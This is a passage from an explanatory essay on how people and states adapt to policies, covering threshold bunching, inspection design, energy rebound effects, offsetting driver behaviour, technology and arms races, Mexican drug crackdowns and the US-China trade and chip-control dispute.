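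If a rule has a fixed threshold, people know in advance what number they need. As in strategic classification, they can adjust whatever the rule measures until they qualify. This often appears in the data as *bunching*, an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold.

The cluster of car models just above the steps of the US Gas Guzzler Tax is one example. Of the 249 models nearest a step, 150 were just above it. If ratings on either side of a step were equally likely, at least that many would fall just above by chance only about 7 times in 10,000. Sallee and Slemrod, in the pages reproduced in *Strategic Adjustment*, also note that the main exceptions were very expensive high-performance cars, whose buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars of tax.

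Moving from 20.4 to 20.5 miles per gallon saves only about 0.5% of a car's fuel, but the gas guzzler tax seems to have had a larger effect too. When it began in 1980, it applied to cars below 15 miles per gallon, and by 1983 the limit had risen to 19. Each year, most of the cars that would have been just below the new limit disappeared, and the whole range of ratings shifted upwards. The sharp 1979 rise in oil prices may have contributed, so this shift is weaker evidence about the tax than the crowding of ratings at each tax step.

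Bunching can also be pure evasion. *Strategic Adjustment* cites an estimate that New York City schools manipulated about 5.8% of scores on core exams between 2004 and 2010, including roughly 45% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short of a pass mark. The pupils had learned no more than before. In both cases, researchers could detect the response without observing it directly, by estimating what the scores or ratings would have looked like without a threshold, but they could not tell from the bunching alone which cars or pupils it had affected.

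### When random inspection works

Random inspections leave people no safe time or place to break a rule. A vendor who earns $20 a day from hake and faces a $200 fine gains from selling it openly only if the chance of an inspection is below 10%. Suppose this vendor works at two markets, and inspectors can visit one of them each week. If they always visit the same market, the vendor sells hake freely at the other. If they choose at random, the chance of an inspection is 50% at each market, so the vendor stops selling hake at both.

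With too few inspectors, however, spreading them out may deter nobody. If the total chance of a visit is only 15%, splitting it evenly between two markets gives each 7.5%, which isn't enough to deter sellers. Concentrating on one market would at least stop open sales there. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak proved a general version of this result for the long run.

The chance of inspection also has to be higher once people know how to hide. For the experienced vendor, who can fool inspectors 60% of the time, selling secretly is profitable as long as the chance of inspection is below 20%. Dividing inspections evenly, with a 15% chance at each market, would deter a beginner but not this vendor. Inspectors can't solve this by changing the timetable alone. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), an earlier version of the hake study, cites Okat's prediction that people who face the same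 audit method many times may learn its weaknesses. Inspectors might therefore do better to vary how they search as well as when, but the Chilean experiment didn't test this because inspectors followed their usual procedure throughout.

Banerjee and colleagues used their model to search for the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints. For drivers with little experience of enforcement, the best plan was to spread the checkpoints over 100 days, with 8 on the favourite road and 12 on the other two. In the simulation, this cut drunk driving by 67%, or by 72% if the police also announced that the campaign had begun. Police can therefore gain by publicising a crackdown while keeping the places and dates secret.

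For drivers who already knew the police's habits well, the best plan was a 20-day crackdown with 90% of checkpoints on the favourite road. These drivers had little left to learn, so the aim was to show as many of them as possible, as soon as possible, that a crackdown had started. Nobody has tried either plan on real roads, so both depend on the model being right.

### Measuring what people hide

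Sernapesca could not have judged its campaign by counting fines, because its inspectors seldom fined anyone for "frozen" hake. The mystery shoppers gave a better measure because they weren't part of the enforcement. If Sernapesca had used the shoppers' reports to punish vendors, vendors would have had a reason to turn strangers away, making the reports less reliable.

Planners can sometimes get an independent measure without going undercover. In Rajasthan, the researchers counted accidents across each station's whole area, so drivers couldn't affect the results just by taking another road. In Ecuador, the researchers looked at the tax due as well as the revenue that companies received notices to correct. In each case, they measured something closer to the planner's real aim than the figure the enforcers checked.

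As with the British measures against card fraud, an early evaluation can overstate the lasting effect, because people need time to find a way round new rules. In Chile, an evaluation after the first week of inspections would have found little difference between frequent and infrequent visits, and little hidden or frozen fish. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also mention a monitoring scheme to penalise nurses who neglected their work, which was effective at first but had no effect within 18 months because health officials undermined it.

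Accidents stayed lower for at least 90 days after the rotating checkpoints ended, and the information campaign in Chile still had some effect on consumers six months later. The Chilean government decided to expand that campaign, partly because it expected vendors to find new ways round inspections. Sernapesca also made its inspections less predictable and aimed them at the most important markets, according to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the study.

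## Rebound that uses up the expected gain

Unlike the Ecuadorian companies that padded their costs to deceive the tax authority, a household that buys a more efficient air conditioner has nothing to hide, but it may still use up part of the saving by running the machine for longer. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A more efficient model would use 90 if nobody changed their habits. If the lower running cost leads people to use 1 kilowatt-hour more, they lose a tenth of the expected 10 kilowatt-hour saving.

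Energy economists call this lost share the *rebound effect*. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) defines it as the offset ratio with energy saved as the outcome, usually given as a percentage.

### Driving further on each litre

People buy fuel for what it provides, such as distance driven, which energy economists call an *energy service*. Suppose a car travels *e* kilometres on a litre and a litre costs *P*, so that each kilometre costs *P*/*e*. Suppose also that demand for driving has a price elasticity of −*η*, meaning that a 1% rise in the cost of a kilometre reduces driving by about *η*%. Then, for some constant *A*:

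distance = A × (P/e)^(−η)

fuel used = distance ÷ e = A × P^(−η) × e^(η − 1)

A 1% gain in efficiency therefore changes fuel use by about (*η* − 1)%. If people drove as far as before, it would change fuel use by −1%. The rebound is 1 − (1 − *η*)/1, which equals *η*.

If *η* is 0.2 and a new car needs 10% less fuel per kilometre, its owner drives about 2% further and saves about 8% of the fuel. If *η* is 1.5, the owner drives 17% further and burns 5% more fuel than before.

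Real elasticities are much closer to the first case. In the studies Gillingham and colleagues considered most reliable for rich countries, *η* was generally between 0.05 and 0.4 for driving, petrol and household electricity. Most of these studies pointed to a rebound of 5 to 25%.

Many of these studies measured how people respond to energy prices and assumed that they respond to efficiency in the same way. In theory they should, because both change the cost of driving a kilometre. But drivers see the price of fuel every time they fill up, and may pay less attention to efficiency. Studies comparing the two have reached different conclusions about which drivers respond to more.

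An efficient product may differ from the old one in other ways. Mexico helped households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler found that the new refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7%, and that households with new air conditioners used more electricity than before. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new refrigerators may have been larger and the new air conditioners quieter. If so, much of the apparent rebound came from better appliances, and an elasticity would not have predicted it.

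The simple derivation treats the efficiency gain as free, but a government standard may make products more expensive and leave households with less to spend on everything else. Stern describes a model by Fullerton and Ta in which tightening a costly standard saves more energy than the standard itself requires, a negative rebound. In the same model, if manufacturers already have to meet a standard, an invention that makes it cheaper to meet saves no energy directly but leaves buyers with more money, so energy use rises.

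### From one car to a whole economy

The extra driving is a *direct* rebound. The owner may also spend the money saved on something else that uses energy, which is an *indirect* rebound. A flight would use up far more of the energy saving than a shelf of books.

If many people buy efficient cars, demand for oil falls and so does its price, which encourages everyone else to use more. For a small fall in demand, the share of the saving lost in this way is:

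price rebound = η(D) ÷ (η(D) + η(S))

Here *η*(D) and *η*(S) are the sizes of the price elasticities of demand and supply. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the rebound is 29%. With a demand elasticity of 0.6 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, it is 75%. Gillingham and colleagues expect a rebound of 20 to 30% for oil, because they think producers respond considerably to prices in the long run. This effect can't cause backfire by itself, since the ratio stays below 1 as long as supply responds to price at all.

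Backfire needs something stronger, such as economic growth. It is also known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient use of coal would increase the demand for it. He worried that fuel prices would rise as British mines went deeper, and he thought better engines would not solve the problem because they would make industry expand. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), he called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas".

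The *economy-wide* rebound combines all these effects, and estimates of it vary widely. In 2015 Gillingham and colleagues thought it would seldom exceed 60%, with roughly 30 points coming from consumers, 25 from energy prices and 5 from growth. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021), Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues found an average of 58% across 21 studies that simulated whole economies and 71% across 12 studies that used other methods.

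Some recent estimates for the United States are higher still. *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect* (2021) puts the rebound at around 100% after four years. In *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021) added four European countries and more control variables, and estimated rebounds of 78 to 101%. In *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, Santetti (2025) let the relationships between energy use, prices and economic activity change over time, and also found a rebound close to 100% within about three years.

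One reason for the disagreement is uncertainty about how easily firms can use energy in place of labour and machinery. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. In a simple growth model that Stern reviews, the short-run rebound is:

R = σ ÷ (1 − energy's share of costs)

In Stern's formula, if energy makes up a tenth of costs, an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 0.3 gives a rebound of 33%, 0.7 gives 78% and 1 gives 111%. Some research puts *σ* between 0.6 and 1. At 0.6, a third of the expected saving remains, while at 1 energy use rises, which is known as backfire. Gillingham and colleagues expect little substitution. They cite a model that sets *σ* at 0.8, which implies a rebound of 89%, but they suspect that *σ* is lower.

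The size of the rebound also depends on location. In two of the studies that Brockway and colleagues reviewed, researchers simulated a 5% efficiency gain across all producers. The rebound was about 30% for the United Kingdom and over 130% for Scotland, largely because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to the rest of Britain and could sell more if its electricity became cheaper.

The estimates near 100% have a different weakness. Nobody directly observes the efficiency of a whole economy, so researchers look for unexpected falls in energy use that prices and economic activity don't explain, treat them as efficiency gains, and measure how long they last. But a mild winter would also reduce energy use for a while, and the return of normal weather would then look like a complete rebound. Unless the models rule out every such temporary cause, their estimates of the rebound will tend to be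 too high.

The evidence for a modest direct rebound is therefore good. An economy-wide rebound of more than half the expected savings is plausible, but full cancellation remains unproven. A planner can be fairly confident that efficient refrigerators will reduce the electricity that refrigerators use, but much less confident about their effect on national energy use. Brockway and colleagues found that most of the models behind the leading global energy scenarios include only some of the causes of rebound, so those scenarios may understate future energy demand.

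Whether a rebound is bad depends on the planner's aim. Someone who runs an efficient air conditioner for longer is more comfortable, and Gillingham and colleagues argue that trying to suppress such gains usually does more harm than good, unless the extra energy causes severe pollution. If the aim is to burn less fuel, a tax can keep the cost of the service from falling. Santetti describes a model of Austrian households by Kulmer and Seebauer in which a 43% tax on fossil fuel removed a 65% rebound.

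### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman applied similar reasoning to road safety. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, who may respond by driving faster or paying less attention. Peltzman compared the American death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the safety rules of 1966 and found no benefit, which implies an offset ratio of about 1. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), he recalled that the rules had caused more accidents.

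An example shows how much driving would have to change. Laboratory evidence suggests that seat belts prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. Suppose that nobody wears a belt, and that 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year. If everyone in a car then wears a belt, belts prevent 45% of deaths, and drivers are as careful as before, belts save 15,750 lives a year.

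If crashes of every kind rise by 10%, 21,175 people die inside cars and 5,500 die outside them. The belts then save 13,325 lives, and the offset ratio is 0.15. Crashes would have to rise by about 65% to cancel the whole benefit. But belts don't protect people outside cars, so any increase in crashes makes them worse off. Researchers can look for careless driving by counting deaths in this group.

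The early tests conflicted. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but the benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some, but had used aggregate data, such as national totals, instead of records of individual drivers.

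Many studies also had trouble separating cause from effect. People are more likely to wear a belt when they think the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't make anyone careless. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), addressed this problem by using belt laws, which American states adopted at different times between 1984 and 1997. They first estimated that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, while laws letting police fine only drivers stopped for something else raised it by about 11. They then estimated how deaths changed with the part of belt use that the laws explained.

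Deaths inside cars fell, while deaths outside cars did not change significantly. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of the earlier findings of careless driving only when they did not correct for the problem of cause and effect.

Cohen and Einav still estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90% would save only 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the 5,536 the federal government expected. They found no clear sign of worse driving, so it would be a mistake to treat the government's figure as the direct effect and infer an offset ratio of 0.46 to 0.73. The government's figure may have been too high. Or the people who buckle up because of a law may crash less often than those who still refuse, in which case their belts save fewer lives.

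Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. The stricter laws reduced the death rate inside cars by 5 to 9%. In the main analysis, no law affected deaths outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars rose in three of four analyses after states moved from the weaker law to the stricter one.

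Counting deaths outside cars would also miss drivers who take more risks on motorways, where there are few pedestrians. So Peltzman's mechanism may well be real, but the claim that it cancels the benefit has not held up for seat belts.

Riskier driving may still cancel out safety improvements in motor racing. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more reason to speed than ordinary drivers, who would only get home a few minutes earlier, because speeding may win them the race and they have to worry that their rivals will speed too.

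### When someone else pockets the benefit

Students who receive government aid may lose much of the benefit to their university even if they don't change their own behavior. *Strategic Adjustment* cites no study for its figure of 30 cents saved per dollar of aid, so it is safer to treat the figure as an illustration than as a measured constant.

In a standard supply-and-demand model, the figure should vary with how responsive students and universities are to price. If aid makes students willing to pay more, universities capture a share equal to the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the demand and supply elasticities, the same formula as for the oil price. For universities to capture 70 cents of each dollar, the number of students wanting a place has to be 7/3 times as responsive to price as the number of places. If the number of places is four times as responsive as the number of students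 wanting one, universities capture only 20 cents.

In this model, everyone pays the same price. But a university that knows how much federal aid each student receives can either cut its own grant to that student, without changing other students' fees, or raise the fee for everyone. A researcher who compares aided and unaided students at the same university will detect the first response but miss the second, because both groups pay the higher fee. Two careful studies could therefore report quite different rates of capture for the same policy. Some of the captured money may also return to students as better teaching, which a study of prices alone would not show.

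Drivers, universities and racing teams all change their behaviour for their own reasons, but only some of them need to anticipate what others will do. A driver deciding how far to go considers the cost of fuel, so planners can usually predict the result from an elasticity alone. A university has to judge what students will still pay and what competing universities will charge. It may want more people to get degrees, as the government does, but the two have conflicting interests over who keeps the money.

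People can also undermine a policy without opposing it. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) models citizens protecting themselves from terrorism, for example by moving an office to the suburbs or avoiding crowded places. Each person's choice affects the safety of those who remain. The citizens and the government both want less harm from terrorism, but the citizens' separate decisions can still defeat the purpose of the policy.

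### Racing away a safety improvement

Competitors have a stronger reason than consumers to trade safety for other benefits. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous new military technology. Each state can improve its performance by accepting less safety, and a disaster would affect them all. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

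A simpler model shows how such a race can use up a safety improvement. Two competitors choose speeds *s*1 and *s*2. The chance of a disaster is (*s*1 + *s*2)/*k*, where a higher *k* means safer technology. The winner gets a prize worth 1, while the loser gets nothing, and after a disaster neither gets anything. The first competitor's expected payoff is:

[s1^r ÷ (s1^r + s2^r)] × [1 − (s1 + s2)/k]

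The first bracket is the chance of winning, and *r* measures how decisive the race is. In equilibrium:

speed of each = k × r ÷ (2(1 + r))

chance of disaster = r ÷ (1 + r)

The risk of disaster does not depend on *k*. If *r* is 1 and *k* is 100, each competitor chooses a speed of 25 and the risk is 50%. Better safety technology then doubles *k* to 200. If both stayed at 25, the risk would fall to 25%. But if one stayed at 25, the other would speed up to about 46, and once each responds to the other, both end up at 50. That returns the risk to 50%, so the offset ratio is 1. In a more decisive race, with an *r* of 2, the risk is 67% whatever the value of *k*, in line with the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

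The complete offset depends on the strong assumptions that speed has no drawback except risk and that competitors can always go faster. If each unit of speed also cost 1% of the prize, the risk would start at 25%, and doubling *k* would reduce it to about 17%. At unchanged speeds it would have fallen to 12.5%, so the offset ratio is one third. If speed had no such cost but neither competitor could go faster than 30, doubling *k* would reduce the risk from 50% to 30%, an offset ratio of 0.2. An enforceable agreement to stay at 25 would preserve the whole improvement.

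The model also assumes that losing is as bad as a disaster. If second place were worth half as much as first, the risk would be 25% instead of 50%, though doubling *k* still wouldn't lower it. Hostility matters in a similar way in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models how great powers compete over risky technologies in areas such as AI. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When the rivals are bitter enemies and the one behind is capable, it may use the technology before catching up.

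Telling competitors more about each other is not a reliable remedy. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but have more reason to cut corners on safety when they discover they are close.

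## Escalation between opponents

When a state buys missiles to gain a lead over its neighbour, the neighbour may buy missiles too, which gives the first state a reason to buy more. Such escalation can make a policy cost much more and achieve less than the planner expected.

### Richardson's arms race

In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described arms races with two equations:

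change in x = k·y − α·x + g

change in y = l·x − β·y + h

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' military spending. The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending, and *α* and *β* how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The terms *g* and *h* cover everything else that makes a side arm, such as ambitions and old grievances. Spending settles down if the restraints outweigh the reactions:

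α × β > k × l

In the simplest case, *α* and *β* are 1. Suppose each side spends a base amount of 10 plus half of what the other spends. Both spend 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. One side then raises its base amount from 10 to 20. If the rival stayed at 20, the first side would spend 30 and lead by 10. But the rival responds by going to 25, the first side goes to 32.5, and so on, until they settle at 33.3 and 26.7. The first side now spends 13.3 more than it did at the start and leads by 6.7.

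| Response to each unit of the other's spending | Spending before | Spending after | First side's extra spending | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 each | 20 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 each | 33.3 and 26.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 each | 152.6 and 147.4 | 52.6 | 5.3 |

If the lead is the outcome that matters, the offset ratio is 0.33 when both sides' response is 0.5 and 0.47 when it is 0.9. These ratios leave out the cost of the lead, which rises much faster. Each unit of lead costs 1 if the rival doesn't respond, 2 if both sides' response is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.9.

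When both responses are above 1, each reaction is larger than the one before. If both are 1.1, an extra 10 provokes 11, then 12.1, then 13.3. No level of spending satisfies both sides, so the race continues until one of them runs out of money, they agree to stop or they fight. A strong response from one side isn't enough by itself to cause this, because spending settles whenever the product of the two responses is below 1. If one side responds by 1.5 and the other by 0.5, the product is 0.75, and with a base of 10 each, they settle at 100 and 60.

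Strong responses can also drive spending down. Suppose the two sides are on good terms, and each responds by spending 1.5 times what the other just spent, minus 10. If both spend exactly 20, nothing changes. If both start at 22, they go to 23, then 24.5, and keep climbing. If both start at 18, they go to 17, then 15.5, and eventually disarm. Here a small cut by both sides could end the race.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations treat arms as strategic complements but assume that neither side looks ahead. A state that looked ahead would see that gaining a lead of 5.3 would require adding 52.6 to its own arms, and might decide not to raise its base.

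### The security dilemma

A state may arm in response to another state that only wants to protect itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation in a 1978 article on the *security dilemma*. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. If it acquires new weapons, its neighbour can't be sure what they are for, and even if the neighbour trusts the present government, it can't be sure about the next one. So the neighbour arms as well, and both may end up poorer and in more danger although neither wanted a war.

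Jervis argued that the security dilemma is more severe when attack is easier than defence, and when others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Others can't tell defence from offence | Others can tell defence from offence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier** | Most dangerous, since every purchase looks like a threat and waiting is risky | Peaceful states can identify one another, but still have to prepare for aggressors |
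| **Defence is easier** | A dilemma remains, but modest responses are enough | Safest, since states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Both conditions affect the size of the response in Richardson's equations. If one defender can hold off three attackers, a state whose neighbour recruits 30 soldiers needs only 10 more. If the neighbour builds a fixed fortress instead, the state may need none. Even a fortress can help the neighbour attack, though, because it frees soldiers to fight somewhere else.

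With nuclear weapons, the labels "offensive" and "defensive" can be misleading. Each superpower in the Cold War relied on being able to retaliate after an attack. A shield over one side's cities weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, so the other side may see it as preparation for a first strike.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In 1967, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara warned that any build-up of nuclear forces, offensive or defensive, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He said this "action-reaction phenomenon" drove the arms race. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes his speech to argue against it.

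Missile defence seems at first to fit McNamara's account. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a defence against ballistic missiles. An attacker can beat such a defence by putting several warheads, known as MIRVs, on each missile and aiming them at separate targets, which gives the defender more to shoot down. The Russian analysts Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the Americans developed MIRVs to counter the Soviet defence, and that this put pressure on the Soviet Union to develop MIRVs too. South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series* finds their case convincing.

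The United States deployed a land-based missile with three warheads in 1970 and a submarine missile with up to 14 in 1971. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, which removed much of the original reason for putting multiple independently targeted warheads on a missile (MIRVs), but they did not limit MIRVs. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, in a chapter of the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, explain that the United States kept its lead in warheads to compensate for having fewer missile launchers. By the end of the Cold War each side had deployed more than 10,000 warheads.

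Some of this would probably have happened without Soviet missile defence. Green and Long report that the US Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their hardened silos, and MIRVs were useful for that too. American leaders also believed that allies and rivals would judge them by the nuclear balance. The Soviet defence may have hastened MIRVs, but it can't have been the only reason for them, since the Americans kept improving them for nearly two decades after the 1972 agreement.

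The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the wider idea of a spiralling arms race in two articles in 1974. According to his former colleague Gregory Jones, in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), one of Wohlstetter's graphs showed that the total number of American strategic nuclear weapons had fallen. Wohlstetter also compared past American intelligence forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built, and found that the forecasts had tended to underestimate Soviet deployments. This contradicted the usual story that the United States exaggerated the threat and then overreacted.

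Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had debated Wohlstetter in the 1970s, replied to Jones that these figures were selective. American officials had regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and their progress with multiple warheads. The United States was also well ahead in ballistic missile warheads, and its number rose quickly once it deployed MIRVs. Both men's figures can be right because the total also includes other weapons, such as aircraft bombs. Wohlstetter's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that there was a race in which everything grew, but weaker against the claim that each side improved the weapons that worried the other most.

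Spending figures are similarly weak evidence of whether rivals react to each other's weapons programmes. Trachtenberg and colleagues note that US defence spending fell by 38% in real terms between 1968 and 1978 while the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces. They also quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." But 1968 was at the height of the Vietnam War, so much of the fall had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. New weapons also take years to develop, so a reaction may not appear in the budget until long after the move that prompted it. If, as McNamara thought, states react to what an opponent could realistically do, the reaction may even come before the opponent acts.

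A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues cite, offers a plausible compromise. It concluded that the Soviet Union responded to advances in American technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its defence industry. On this account, the United States would not have slowed Soviet production by ceasing to build missiles, though it might have had more success by giving up a new technology.

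Some American moves may even have led the Soviet Union to do less. Trachtenberg and colleagues suggest that better American air defences in the 1950s and early 1960s led Soviet planners to put less emphasis on bombers. They also credit the American missiles deployed in Europe in the 1980s with making possible the treaty that abolished that class of missile. They favour modernising American nuclear forces and rely heavily on interviews with former officials, some of whom had defended these programmes in office. However, a 1981 official Pentagon history that they quote also found "complex patterns of mutual influence" instead of a regular cycle.

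### Crackdowns on Mexican drug traffickers

Historians can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without missile defences, but researchers studying escalation within a country sometimes have a better comparison. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) uses one from Mexico's local elections.

The conservative National Action Party (PAN) led the Mexican government's campaign against drug trafficking, which cost about $9 billion a year, and PAN mayors helped carry it out. Dell compared municipalities where a PAN candidate narrowly won between 2007 and 2010 with those where one narrowly lost. When a few votes decide an election, the winner is close to random, and the two groups were alike beforehand, including in their trends in violence. Comparing all towns with and without crackdowns would be misleading, because governments may crack down where they already expect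 violence.

Municipalities where a PAN mayor took office had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 inhabitants each year than those where a mayor from another party did. Drug-related violence rose to 5.5 times its earlier level where PAN had narrowly won, and doubled where it had narrowly lost. The difference lasted for the mayor's whole term.

Police and traffickers clashed more often under PAN mayors, but more than 85% of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another. Dell argues that a crackdown weakened the gang in control of a town, and rival gangs then fought to take it over. The killings rose mostly in the places that were probably worth most to traffickers. So a planner who considered only how the targeted gang would respond could have missed the main danger, which came from its rivals.

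To find out where the drugs went, Dell mapped the road network and predicted the cheapest routes from drug-producing areas to the US border. The simplest version of the model assumed that traffickers took the most direct route that avoided towns where PAN had narrowly won. When a predicted route moved into a municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%, and the chance of a drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Dell had not used the seizures to predict the routes, so they are a good check on the model. Traffickers had shifted routes before, as when cocaine moved from the Caribbean to Mexico, but here the timing of elections makes it easier to identify the cause.

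The violence along the new routes was small compared with the violence in the towns that had crackdowns, so most of the extra deaths came from escalation at the original target rather than from substitution. Dell couldn't estimate what share of the traffic moved to other routes, but thought a large, lasting fall in drug use was unlikely. Mexico's share of the American heroin market even rose during the campaign.

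Crackdowns explain only part of Mexico's violence. Marginal Revolution's *The Mexican drug war and its intensification* (2019) quotes research by the economist Fernanda Sobrino, who found that after 2010 more cartels moved into areas suited to growing opium poppies, and that killings rose with each additional cartel. She attributes part of the national increase to gangs fighting over the heroin market. This is compatible with Dell's result, which covers only the additional rise in violence where PAN won. Violence also doubled where PAN narrowly lost, and competition over heroin could be part of the reason.

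### Tariffs, chips and rare earths

In July 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China put the same tariff on $34 billion of American goods that day. The dispute has since spread from tariffs to technology and raw materials.

| Date | What happened | Evidence of a response |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Both countries impose tariffs | Strong: equal amounts on the same day |
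| October 2022 | US restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Weak: the US acted mainly for its own security aims |
| 2023 | China requires licences to export gallium, a metal used in chips | Moderate: it followed the chip controls, but China gave other reasons |
| December 2024 | China bans gallium exports to the US | Strong: a day after new US chip controls |
| April 2025 | US raises tariffs; China raises its own and restricts rare-earth exports | Strong: within days |
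| Autumn 2025 | US extends its controls to companies half-owned by restricted firms; China widens its rare-earth controls | Strong: both suspended these steps in one deal |
| November 2026 | US restricts Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres | Strong: aimed at a way round earlier controls |

The tariffs of April 2025 come close to Richardson's borderline case, a response of exactly 1. The United States announced a new tariff of 34%, and China matched it. The United States raised it to 84%, China matched that, and then both went to 125%. China then said it would ignore further increases because American goods could no longer sell there. The two governments agreed to large cuts in May.

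China dominates the production of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things. Its export controls on them have lasted longer than the tariffs that provoked them, most of which the United States has since scaled back, according to *China's Tight Control Over Rare Earths Remains Painful Legacy of Invalidated Tariffs*. The Wire China (2025) reported that China's expansion of the controls in October 2025 forced Washington to delay a major extension of its own export controls. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made the resulting deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its latest restrictions for a year, according to China Economic Review's *China-US agree rare earth truce, halt some other trade restrictions*.

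Official announcements are a poor guide to what happened next. China shipped 33.2 million kilograms of rare-earth magnets worldwide in the six months after the deal that Global Trade Alert, a trade policy monitor, examined. It had never shipped more than 28.3 million in the same months of the four previous years, yet it sent the United States fewer magnets than in any of those years. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) put the shortfall at 20% compared with 2022 to 2024. American imports of rare earths as a whole fell further. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found in November 2026 that they were still nearly 75% below their earlier level, Newsroom America reported.

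American tariffs may have reduced demand for Chinese magnets, so China's licensing may not explain the whole shortfall. The evidence of restricted supply is clearer for gallium, because weak foreign demand would have lowered the price outside China. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that this price instead reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

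Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found a way round the chip controls, which barred them from buying the best American chips but not from renting computing time on those chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells Chinese firms computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. Authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

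In mid-November 2026 the US government issued a rule whose stated purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion.

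China did not immediately retaliate. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Five days later, China extended its suspension of a set of mineral controls into 2027 (The News International, 2026, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*). It had already extended its suspension of the wider rare-earth controls, but only until January. Short extensions let China keep threatening to reimpose controls while it waits to see how strictly the United States enforces the new rule. The truce has also survived smaller clashes. In June 2026, China put 10 American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government contracts (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*).

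Supporters can argue that the chip controls work despite the evasion. It is easier to cut off access to a chip in Malaysia than to one in Beijing, and a company that rents computing power depends on the provider's government. The demand for rented American chips also suggests that Chinese chips can't yet fully replace them, although renting has offset part of the controls' effect.

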